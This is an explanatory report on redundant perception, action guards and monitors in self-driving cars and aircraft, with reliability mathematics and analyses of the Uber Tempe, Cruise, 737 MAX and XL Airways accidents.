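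P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *q*_B

In their example, *C* is one in 100,000, *p*_A is one in 1,000 and *q*_B is one in 100, so the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. Improving *p*_A and *q*_B to one in 10,000 each would make their product a thousand times smaller, but *C* would stay the same, so the total would only halve.

Littlewood and Rushby also report a later method that does not require the assessors' beliefs about the two channels to be independent. It multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that *p*_A is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that *q*_B is too, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

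### Why a learned checker cannot readily claim perfection

The evidence for perfection might include a formal specification of the safety property, a proof that the channel satisfies it, and tests without a failure. Nobody can write the specification for a learned pedestrian detector, and its tests reveal failures. A single failure disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require developers to replace the whole channel. The lidar detector that Cao and colleagues tested missed about half of the annotated pedestrians. For such a checker *q*_B is 1, so the bound is *p*_A, the same as without a checker. The checker may still prevent many collisions, but developers need evidence about coincident failures to claim credit for it.

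Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection. This weaker requirement does not help much with learned perception, because developers cannot demonstrate such a small failure probability.

Conventional software avoids these problems, but its sensors may still mislead it. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset because its rule treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had followed its specification, so better software would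 not have prevented the reset.

A backup brake with flawless code could still stop for a plastic bag, or fail to stop for someone whose coat absorbs laser light. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between a measured property and the real event varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to estimate it as a reliability. Even a simple checker for a car can therefore be possibly perfect only in how it processes the sensor data. Engineers need separate evidence that the data reveal the pedestrian, and if the primary system uses the same sensor, they again have to account for coincident failures.

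A checker also adds the risk of intervening when nothing is wrong. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of monitors, a one-in-1,000 probability that the monitor is imperfect is enough to reduce undetected failures considerably. Controlling the risk from false alarms requires either a much smaller probability, around one in a million, or an intervention with modest consequences. Extensive testing without a false alarm could relax the one-in-a-million requirement to about one in 1,000. The consequences of a warning to a pilot are modest, unlike those of emergency braking on a busy highway.

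Suppressing alarms can also hide real faults. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the pumps could not send its commands. An independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

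### Simplex and the doer/checker pattern

In the doer/checker pattern, a doer computes each command and a checker tests it against safety rules before the machine carries it out. The doer can be complex and learned, because the safety argument relies on the checker. An action guard is a checker of this kind.

The pattern is closely related to an older design called Simplex. As Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*, Simplex runs a high-performance controller and a conservative one in parallel. The designers define a safe region, the set of states that exclude accidents, and within it a smaller recovery region, from which the conservative controller can always keep the machine safe. The high-performance controller operates until the machine reaches the boundary of the recovery region, and then the conservative one takes over. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement,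 with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

For the car approaching the crossing, the recovery region includes every state in which the nearest stationary obstacle is farther away than the car's 14-metre braking distance. Simplex would switch to the braking controller when the obstacle was 14 metres away, however badly the main controller was driving.

This works only if the car knows where the obstacle is. In standard Simplex designs, both controllers receive the same interpreted sensor data, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the car appears to be well inside the recovery region until it hits her. Chow and colleagues point out that Simplex is designed as if the controller were the weakest part of the system, whereas in a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than the controller.

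Most machines also need something to take control after the checker blocks a command. A warehouse robot can often just stop, but a car in the middle lane of a highway has to keep steering. TTTech Auto's *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled* describes a commercial design that the company developed with the chip maker Infineon. A "Doer" computer drives the car, and a "Fallback" computer takes over if the Doer fails. According to the announcement, this is meant to keep features such as highway driving and valet parking safe when individual functions fail. This kind of failover can handle a computer that stops working, but it doesn't help when a working computer's local model wrongly shows an empty road, unless another component recognises the error.

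### Kopetz's division into four roles

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who specialises in dependable real-time systems, proposed a more complete division that assigns driving, monitoring, fallback and the final decision to separate subsystems. In the TTTech Auto patent *Fault-tolerant computer system for assisted and autonomous driving*, Poledna, Kopetz and colleagues (2021) describe a system of this form with five parts, one of which contains the sensors. The primary and tertiary parts each interpret information about the surroundings and produce a trajectory, a planned path with speeds. The secondary part is the monitor, and the decision part determines which trajectory the car follows.

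Separating the decision into its own part helps with assurance. That part can be a single point of failure, but it needs only the proposed trajectories and the monitor's verdict, so it can be far simpler than anything that interprets an image. This makes it a much better candidate for possible perfection than the three parts that supply its inputs.

Like any action guard, the monitor can protect a pedestrian the primary part failed to detect only if it interprets sensor data itself. Engineers then have to divide the sensors between the two parts so that no single failure causes errors in both. A patent shows what its inventors claim to have designed, but it is not evidence that a production car contains the system or that the system works as intended.

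### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Mobileye's True Redundancy does not specify what the car should do when its channels disagree. The company addressed this as part of a wider safety framework, announced in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). The framework requires the car to go at least as long between failures as statistics on human drivers imply. It also requires the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about where the boundary of reasonable risk lies.

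*Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a trade report by Driving Vision News, describes how Mobileye sorts errors into three groups. A baby lying in the road is an example of an unreasonable risk, which developers must eliminate through analysis and testing. Two tyres going flat at once is a reasonable risk. The third group consists of rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. Mobileye uses redundancy for these and aims to ensure that a failure must involve at least two subsystems.

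The simplest rule is a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, two of the three sensors must agree. But as Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a vote has no clear meaning when the answer is not yes or no. If three systems predict the position of the lane, they may give three different answers, with no majority.

Mobileye's solution gives the three systems different jobs. The Primary predicts where the lane is. The Guardian judges only whether that prediction is valid, which is a yes-or-no question. The Fallback makes its own prediction. If the Guardian accepts the Primary's prediction, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses the Fallback's. The same rule can choose between whole trajectories. In Mobileye's example of a braking decision, the camera is the Primary, radar is the Guardian and lidar is the Fallback.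 If the camera and radar disagree about whether to brake, lidar must agree with one of them, so the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

No single error leads to a wrong result, but any two do.

| Which systems are wrong | What the car uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | Fallback's answer | Correct |
| Guardian only | Fallback's answer | Correct |
| Fallback only | Primary's answer | Correct |
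| Primary and Guardian | Primary's answer | Wrong |
| Primary and Fallback | Fallback's answer | Wrong |
| Guardian and Fallback | Fallback's answer | Wrong |

If each system is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, adding up the last three cases and the case in which all three are wrong gives:

P(wrong result) = 3ε² − 2ε³

A majority vote has exactly the same error rate. If ε is one in 1,000, the car acts on a wrong answer about three times in a million. This agrees with the theorem Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz present, which puts the error on the order of ε².

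The theorem explicitly assumes that errors are independent, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each system still errs once in 1,000 times, but the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.01. Any given pair then errs together about 11 times in a million. The combined system errs between 11 and 33 times in a million, depending on how many of these joint errors all three systems share. This is still a large improvement on a single system, but it is 4 to 11 times the rate for independent errors, so a developer who relied on the theorem would have overstated the system's reliability.

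Like other voting rules, this one can discard a correct report. If the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian, the Guardian accepts the Primary's report of an empty road, and the car ignores the lidar even if the lidar detects her. Driving Vision News describes an alternative in which any sensor can make the car brake. If each sensor had an independent error rate of one in 1,000, this design would miss her once in a billion encounters. However, it would brake unnecessarily about three times in 1,000, compared with about three times in a million under majority voting.

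Mobileye also has an argument for training the systems separately. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider an artificial problem in which the right answer is always +1 or −1. Two simulated sensors, representing radar and lidar, report the answer directly. A third, representing a camera, reports it in a scrambled form that a network must learn to decode. Each sensor is wrong with probability ε. According to their theorem, a single network trained on all three stays at an error rate of ε for about 1/ε times as long as a network would take to learn from the camera alone, which is 1,000 times as long if ε is 0.001. Separately trained networks combined by a majority vote can easily reach an error rate on the order of ε².

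This is a good reason not to rely entirely on one network to combine sensors. But it isn't evidence that real sensors err independently, because the errors in the artificial problem are independent by design.

The real systems could still err together in several ways. They share the scene, and perhaps a map or a clock. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also describe producing training labels automatically and training networks for different products to imitate a single large "teacher" network. If the Primary and the Guardian learned from the same teacher or the same labels, they could inherit the same mistakes. The presentation describes these methods for Mobileye's products in general, so assessors should check whether these two systems share training.

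The decision rule is well documented, and outsiders can verify the mathematics. Whether the rule achieves the advertised safety depends on how often both systems in each pair make errors at the same time on real roads.

### Certified control: evidence instead of a second opinion

Chow and colleagues first considered giving a monitor its own simplified perception, but decided that this could not work. They argue that a monitor should be verifiable, honest and sound. A verifiable monitor is small enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively. An honest one intervenes only when there is a real danger, and a sound one prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

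Existing systems give up one of these properties. Automatic emergency brakes may act too late to prevent a collision, so they are not sound. Systems based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be honest and sound, but they rely on the car's full perception, which nobody can verify. A simple lidar monitor also has to give up a property in snow. If it brakes only when at least a tenth of the laser points ahead are too close, it may miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer than that. With a much lower threshold, snowflakes will trigger it on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow could solve this but would make the monitor harder to verify.

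Their alternative, certified control, requires the main system to provide the evidence. Before each action, the main system sends the monitor a certificate that contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system cannot alter or invent them. The monitor then checks whether the readings justify the action. The design exploits the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

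For driving straight ahead, the certificate consists of lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom, with no horizontal gap wider than a set limit. The main system can leave out points it attributes to snow, as long as the remaining ones cover the lane densely enough.

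Suppose the car's neural network has missed the pedestrian. As the car approaches stopping distance, 14 metres away from her, the main system needs laser points from beyond that distance to cover the whole lane. Her body blocks the laser pulses, which leaves a gap in the certificate where she is standing, so the monitor rejects the certificate. It does the same if her coat absorbs the laser light, because missing data counts against driving on. An ordinary detector can mistake missing echoes for an empty road.

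The permitted gap limits what the monitor can detect. With the setting that Chow and colleagues describe, the certificate rules out objects at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres and at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres. By proportion, the limit is about 13 centimetres at 14 metres, so the monitor would detect a pedestrian 70 centimetres wide at that distance. It could miss the same pedestrian at 96 metres, the stopping distance they use for 70 miles an hour, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it would also miss a motorcycle there. With a smaller permitted gap, the monitor could detect both, but it would need more lidar points and the check would take longer.

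Researchers tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the main system filtered it out, and the monitor correctly allowed the car to continue. They then made the main system wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches. The monitor found the resulting gaps and rejected the certificate. The monitor needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the main system's filtering and certificate software.

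A second kind of certificate covered lane markings. The main system supplied a camera image and the lane lines it had found, and the monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several lane errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct lines because other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 14 metres per second travels 2.5 metres. Chow and colleagues consider this too slow for production but expect that engineers could speed it up.

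The approach is weaker for lane markings. A camera can mistake a streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line, so Chow and colleagues added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. But the monitor had no evidence to check the main system's estimate of where the ground was, so the safety argument had to rely on a complex algorithm outside the monitor.

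The tests are small demonstrations and give no failure rate. A certificate can also show only that the lane is empty now, not that it will stay empty. If a pedestrian is still on the kerb, the lane is clear and the monitor accepts the certificate. To require a lower speed near people who might step out, the monitor would need evidence of which lidar points are people, and judging that evidence could again require sophisticated perception. For objects already in the car's path, though, certified control addresses the problem of two networks missing the same thing more convincingly than the other designs do.

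### Synergistic Redundancy: a narrower kind of perception

In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the checker its own perception, an approach that Chow and colleagues rejected. They keep this perception simple by having it detect only whether something is there, which is all the car needs to know to avoid a collision. Neural networks for object detection usually decide at the same time whether something is there and what it is, so confusion about the type of object can make the car miss it altogether.

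The design has two layers. The mission layer drives the car to its destination and can use neural networks throughout. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify, and it needs only to bring the car to a safe state. The designers must list what each safety-layer algorithm does, what it guarantees and the constraints under which the guarantee holds. The safety layer also monitors these constraints and must take corrective action if any are violated. Engineers isolate the two layers, for example by running them on separate hardware, so that a crash in the mission layer does not stop the safety layer.

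Unlike in Simplex, the layers exchange results while the car is driving. The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the mission layer detects. If the mission layer has missed a dangerous one, the safety layer overrides it. The safety layer also reports faults, including harmless ones, to the relevant part of the mission layer so that the mission layer can correct its perception of the surroundings. If there is no fault but the car is about to violate a safety constraint, the safety layer can signal the mission layer to find a smoother solution than an emergency stop.

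Bansal and colleagues built an example system to prevent collisions with obstacles ahead. Its mission layer was Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its safety layer detected obstacles with Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm whose guarantees and constraints they had analysed in earlier work. In a driving simulator, they recreated a common pattern in real collisions, in which the main system fails to register an obstacle. They report that the safety layer protected the car from such faults and that the combined system behaved safely and predictably within its stated limits.

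The safety layer is sound only where its constraints hold, so the result does not refute Chow and colleagues' argument. Outside those constraints, the car has to slow down, stop or rely on the mission layer. Snow would be a hard test because a conventional lidar algorithm might report the flakes as obstacles or need a complex filter to remove them. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on how much ordinary driving falls within the constraints, and a simulation of selected scenarios cannot establish that.

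Bansal and colleagues see two advantages of their design over certified control. Their safety layer runs alongside the mission layer, so it can report a missed obstacle before the planner has chosen a path, whereas a certificate can be checked only afterwards. The safety layer can also bring the car to a safe state by itself. They concede that it may override the mission layer because of a perception error that did not affect the proposed action, whereas certified control would allow that action. They also suggest that certificates could be added to their design.

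A conventional algorithm is less likely than a second neural network to fail where the first network's training left gaps, but its verified guarantee holds only if the sensor has recorded the obstacle.

### What standards ask for

Safety standards in established industries require engineers to argue for independence and limit how much they can claim. Littlewood and Rushby report that guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors accept no claimed probability of common-cause failure below one in 100,000, however good the evidence appears. If such a limit applied to a car with two perception channels, its developers could not claim a joint failure probability below that limit, even if each channel were excellent.

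Aviation guidelines allow a primary system to have less assurance than its checker. Littlewood and Rushby describe an option in which a system that needs Level A assurance, the highest, combines a Level C operating channel with a Level A monitor. A learned monitor beside a learned primary system does not fit this pattern, because neither component has the strong assurance that would allow the other to have less.

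ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between two components if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. They have to analyse dependent failures, which include failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one component to another. This analysis is well suited to finding a shared power supply or clock, but less suited to finding that two networks with no shared parts miss the same crouching pedestrian.

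Functional safety mainly concerns malfunctions, and a network that misses an unusual pedestrian has not malfunctioned in that sense. A companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) point out that analysts applying these standards have traditionally left out components classified as needing only ordinary quality management, because they do not consider them relevant to safety. The researchers argue that compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 requires analysts to reconsider such a component when it contains AI, because it can still contribute to dangerous behaviour. These components also matter for independence, since an error in a labelling tool or an image-enhancement network that might look harmless by itself could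 reach the primary system and the checker at the same time.

A dependent-failure analysis should therefore include the training data, labels and pretrained networks as well as the parts in the car, although it cannot show how often the two channels fail together.

### The designs compared

The table below compares the six designs. Kopetz's appears in the version in which the monitor interprets sensor data itself.

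| Design | What the checker checks | Own perception? | Are two local models compared? | Response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether the machine is still in the recovery region | No | No | The conservative controller takes over |
| Basic doer/checker | Whether a command obeys safety rules | Not necessarily | No | The checker blocks the command, and the machine stops or uses a fallback |
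| Kopetz's four roles | Whether a trajectory is safe | Yes | Indirectly, through the trajectory | The decision part selects the fallback trajectory |
| Primary-Guardian-Fallback | Whether the Primary's answer is valid | Yes | Only on the answer in question | The car uses the Fallback's answer without a further check |
| Certified control | Whether signed sensor readings justify the action | No, it checks readings that the main system selects | No, there is no second model | The monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one |
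| Synergistic Redundancy | Whether the mission layer has missed an obstacle | Yes, with conventional software | Yes, for the existence of obstacles | The safety layer reports the fault and overrides the mission layer if there is danger |

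## Accident investigations: redundant sensing that did not protect

Accident investigators can reconstruct what each sensor detected, how the software interpreted it and what the machine did next. In two collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians, and in three airliner crashes, at least one sensor supplied correct information that the machine did not use.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar. The timeline below comes from the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

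| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (from lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object (from lidar) | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
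| 2.6 | Bicycle (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (from lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (from lidar) | Into the car's path |

When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second (44 miles an hour). Braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

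The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, and after every change except the last it treated the pedestrian as stationary. The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object with no known speed.

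A stable classification would not have been enough either. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, following its lane, and so predicted that she would stay in the lane beside the car's. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

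Bloomfield and Rushby blame the "flickering" identification partly on a merging rule that preferred first one sensor and then another. The official timeline supports this only for the change from radar to lidar. The NTSB attributes every later classification to lidar, so a better rule for choosing between sensors would not by itself have stopped the flickering. The car detected the person many times but lacked a local model that linked those detections as one person crossing the road.

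This delay left too little time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then waited another second, because Uber had programmed a pause to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. During the pause the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but the car didn't warn her that it had begun. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

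Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, since gentle braking was sufficient at that distance, but success in a replay of a known accident is weak evidence that the software would work in other scenes.

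### The layers that Uber removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians, among other things. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving the car. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The two systems differed in design but could not safely operate together without further engineering.

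Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. That was too late to stop the car completely, but slowing it would have given her time to walk clear.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, slightly below the car's speed at that moment. Still, the simulation is a good reason to keep a simple backup when the main perception system is experimental. Uber restored the Volvo system after the crash, and the NTSB concluded that this added a layer of safety.

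The human operator was the remaining check. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. But on the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone from six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

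The operator's attention depended partly on the automation, even though a person perceives the road very differently from a neural network. The NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune.

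### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about six metres with her trapped underneath. She was severely injured.

Cruise (2024) released a root-cause analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis is not an official investigation, and Cruise removed many technical details before publication. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the published material to build an independent account. The table combines the two, with times measured from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

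| Seconds | What happened | What the taxi perceived |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crossed the taxi's lane ahead of it | A pedestrian who would be out of the way in time |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | A pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | She tumbled off the Nissan and landed in the taxi's lane | A pedestrian at some moments and an unknown object at others |
| −0.25 | The taxi began to brake and steer | Occupied space ahead |
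| 0 | The front bumper hit her | A collision on the side of the taxi |
| 1.8 | The taxi stopped briefly, then moved off | No pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | The taxi began its final stop | Abnormal wheel rotation |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest | No pedestrian underneath |

The taxi's local model was largely correct until the Nissan hit her. The software used it to check whether either of them would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision between them. A second perception system would have supplied the same two positions without adding the missing check.

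Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the impact, although Exponent's figures allow for no delay. Exponent also states that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the taxi had to request braking.

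The more revealing failure came after the impact, when the software misjudged where the taxi had hit the pedestrian. The software located collisions using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The taxi's body hid all but her raised leg from the lidar, and the software placed her beside the taxi and classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi therefore pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

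The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop. The taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Throughout this manoeuvre, a wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Its wrong estimate of her position affected the choice of manoeuvre. According to the analysis released by Cruise, its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not, since it responded to any object other than a vehicle as if it might be a person. The camera captured evidence that the lidar lacked, but the software never used it to correct the local model.

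The taxi stopped because of a much simpler measurement, wheel rotation. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault. Without that response, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The wheel sensors did not depend on recognising a person, so they could still provide useful evidence when perception had failed, but they did so only about four seconds after the taxi had started moving again.

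### Would a second learned system have recognised the scene?

Bloomfield and Rushby use the Cruise collision to explain why they doubt that diverse perception systems fail independently. Some scenes are hard for all such systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels. Developers might well include traffic cones or other objects under the wheels, so every learned system would face the same difficulty of generalising from those objects to a person. They also argue that testing does not cover every such case, because rare difficult scenes keep appearing in new forms.

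The accident plausibly fits the theory of scenes that are hard for every channel, but does not prove it. Nobody has reported running a second, independently trained system on the recordings. The scene also caused different problems for different sensors. The lidar could not see most of the pedestrian. The camera recorded her legs, but the software failed to interpret them. A second network trained to find parts of a body near the car might have recognized them in the same image.

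Cruise's remote staff appear to have understood the scene easily. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact. They saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the taxi was already pulling over. As Koopman argues, the taxi should have needed their permission to move after hitting someone and losing track of her. The remote staff were a diverse channel that could have prevented the dragging if the taxi had waited for them.

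The recall focused on the taxi's response. Documents from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describe a defect in the subsystem that detects a collision and chooses what to do next. That choice depended partly on the location and perceived severity of the impact, so an error in the local model could lead directly to the wrong manoeuvre. Cruise filed the recall on 7 November 2023, while NHTSA was investigating whether the company's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

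### Comparison and voting on two airliners

The next accidents involved no machine learning. The aircraft's sensors measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too high. Each sensor reports a single number, so comparing two of them is much easier than comparing two lists of objects in a street. The accidents are relevant to perception only for what they show about comparison and voting.

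The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Its MCAS flight-control function pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too high, but it used only one sensor at a time and did not compare the two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. A false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

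Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but MCAS did not require that information. The pilots could fly the aircraft without MCAS, so it could safely switch off whenever the readings differed. Boeing's redesign disables MCAS when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A car has no equally simple response when its camera and lidar give conflicting readings about a pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby list the MCAS accidents on the 737 MAX among system failures, in which harm comes from how components interact, even though each component may meet its requirements. A sensor fault started the sequence, but the software then followed a design that relied too heavily on one reading, so more reliable code would have carried out the same commands.

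The flight computers on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors. Before the flight in November 2008, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the flight and held both sensors at almost the same angle. The third sensor still worked, but the computers rejected it because it differed from the other two. When the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its stall protection, the protection did not work. The aircraft crashed into the sea off southern France, killing all seven people on board.

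The computers accepted the readings from the two frozen sensors because they agreed, even though rinsing the aircraft had exposed several sensors to the same cause of failure. Comparing the readings with the aircraft's movement might have revealed the fault, because the angle of attack should rise as an aircraft slows in level flight, but the two frozen readings stayed the same. Similarly, a frozen camera image in a car may agree with an outdated local model, but it will not change as the car moves.

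### What accidents leave unmeasured

Accident reports show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove about 560,000 miles there. One fatal crash in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate between one in 100,000 miles and one in 22 million miles.

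Even this range is too simple. It counts only the route where the crash occurred, which makes the rate look higher than it would for a route chosen in advance. The earlier trips may also have used other software versions, and human operators could take over when the software failed. The crash therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often the perception system lost track of pedestrians or how often several sensors failed on the same person.

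Such an estimate would also need a count of the encounters that ended safely. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. In most of these cases the software, the operator or the pedestrian must have prevented a collision, but the report does not count how often each did so. The report lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars over about 18 months, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the test car, but this list does not show how many collisions a second sensor prevented.

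Companies rarely publish these successes, and they may not fully disclose failures either. The day after the San Francisco collision, Cruise employees showed or tried to show regulators a video of it, but did not point out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. According to the report Cruise released, connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. A public record that depends on such disclosures may lack the details needed to compare failures.

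Commercial aviation has a better system, because airlines must report incidents as well as accidents, and regulators can require repairs across a whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults this way significantly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. They also describe safety performance indicators, which measure how often a system breaks a less critical rule. For example, a car might be required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, so its developers could investigate every closer approach before anyone is hurt.

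Uber could have used a similar indicator in Tempe. Its cars routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so their recordings probably contained earlier cases in which a pedestrian's classification kept changing. Uber could have counted those changes without waiting for an accident or knowing whether the car had avoided the person.
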